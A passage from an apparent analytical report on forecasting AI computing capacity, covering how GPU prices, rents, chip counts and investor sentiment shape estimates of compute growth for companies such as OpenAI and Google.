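The same method works for a single company. Epoch AI reports outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have five to six gigawatts by the end of 2026, 2.5 to 3 times as much as a year earlier. Because newer chips do more computation per watt, Epoch AI expects each company's computing capacity to grow about fourfold. Spending gives a similar estimate for OpenAI, which planned to triple its compute spending to $50 billion in 2026. Combined with a 49% gain in price-performance, that would increase its compute 4.5-fold. Growth would be much lower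 if the higher rents of early 2026 applied to everything OpenAI uses, but a company with long contracts and new hardware pays current rents on only part of its capacity.

*Slowdown After 2028* calculates the growth in computing power of leading training systems from the number and speed of their chips, without using chip prices. It compares the roughly 24,000 A100s used for GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips planned for one site in 2026. The newer system would have about 19 times as many chips, each about eight times as fast, so computing power would grow roughly 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

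Some chip counts depend on price estimates. Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia and AMD have sold by dividing revenue by an estimated average price. Sales of $100 billion would mean 3.3 million chips at $30,000 each but 4.5 million at $22,000, so overestimating the price leads to underestimating the world's computing power. Huang removed much of this uncertainty for one product line when he disclosed the number of H100-generation chips sold, but most sellers don't publish such figures.

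### Why prices still matter over several years

Prices help determine how quickly companies remove supply limits. When rents are high enough to repay the cost of a server in less than a year, cloud companies have a strong reason to build data centres, and memory makers have a reason to add factories. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. A forecaster can therefore treat much of next year's capacity as fixed, but capacity four years from now depends partly on what investors expect to earn.

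Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that growth in computing, investment, hardware and energy can continue until 2030, but names investor sentiment as one thing that could break the trend. High GPU rental prices affect sentiment in both directions, because they attract owners but discourage customers who can't earn enough from the computation to pay for it. If those customers leave, the next round of factories and power connections may not get built.

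Prices also affect who gets the chips. Dean expected the leading AI company's computing power to grow 3.4-fold a year, with 2.25-fold coming from growth in the world's supply and 1.5-fold from a larger share of it. A company has to pay for that larger share, usually by outbidding others. A forecast of one laboratory's largest training run therefore needs an estimate of what that laboratory can afford, as well as a count of the chips that will exist.

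In Dean's figures, the total cost of owning an H100-equivalent falls from $50,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025 and $15,000 in 2027, so compute per dollar grows by 35% a year. That is a little faster than Cotra assumed and slower than the 49% a year Epoch AI has measured since 2023. Dean also estimated that Google spent $22,000 per H100-equivalent on AI servers in 2024, compared with $36,000 to $39,000 for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI, mostly because Google makes its own chips. Estimating Google's computing power that year by applying a single market price to its spending would have given a figure about 40% too low.

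Dean's 2027 price of $15,000 per H100-equivalent now looks low. Huang estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre with Vera Rubin systems costs $60 billion. At Dean's price, that would buy four million H100-equivalents, more than twice what his power figures allow per gigawatt. Rubin may do more per watt than Dean expected, but the memory shortage and Nvidia's margin have also kept prices up. Dean expected the world to spend $1 trillion on AI data centres in 2027. If each H100-equivalent costs $30,000, the same amount of hardware would cost about $2 trillion, which investors may not provide.

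Epoch AI uses prices more directly in a projection of how many large AI models developers will train. It estimates the computation used in the largest training run from investment, FLOP/s per dollar and the length of the run. It treats FLOP/s per dollar as uncertain but makes the same assumptions about it in every scenario, while investment varies. That could overstate the computation in the high-investment scenario, because chips are most likely to become scarce and expensive when spending booms. If investment doubled and prices rose by 30% as a result, computation would increase by only 54%.
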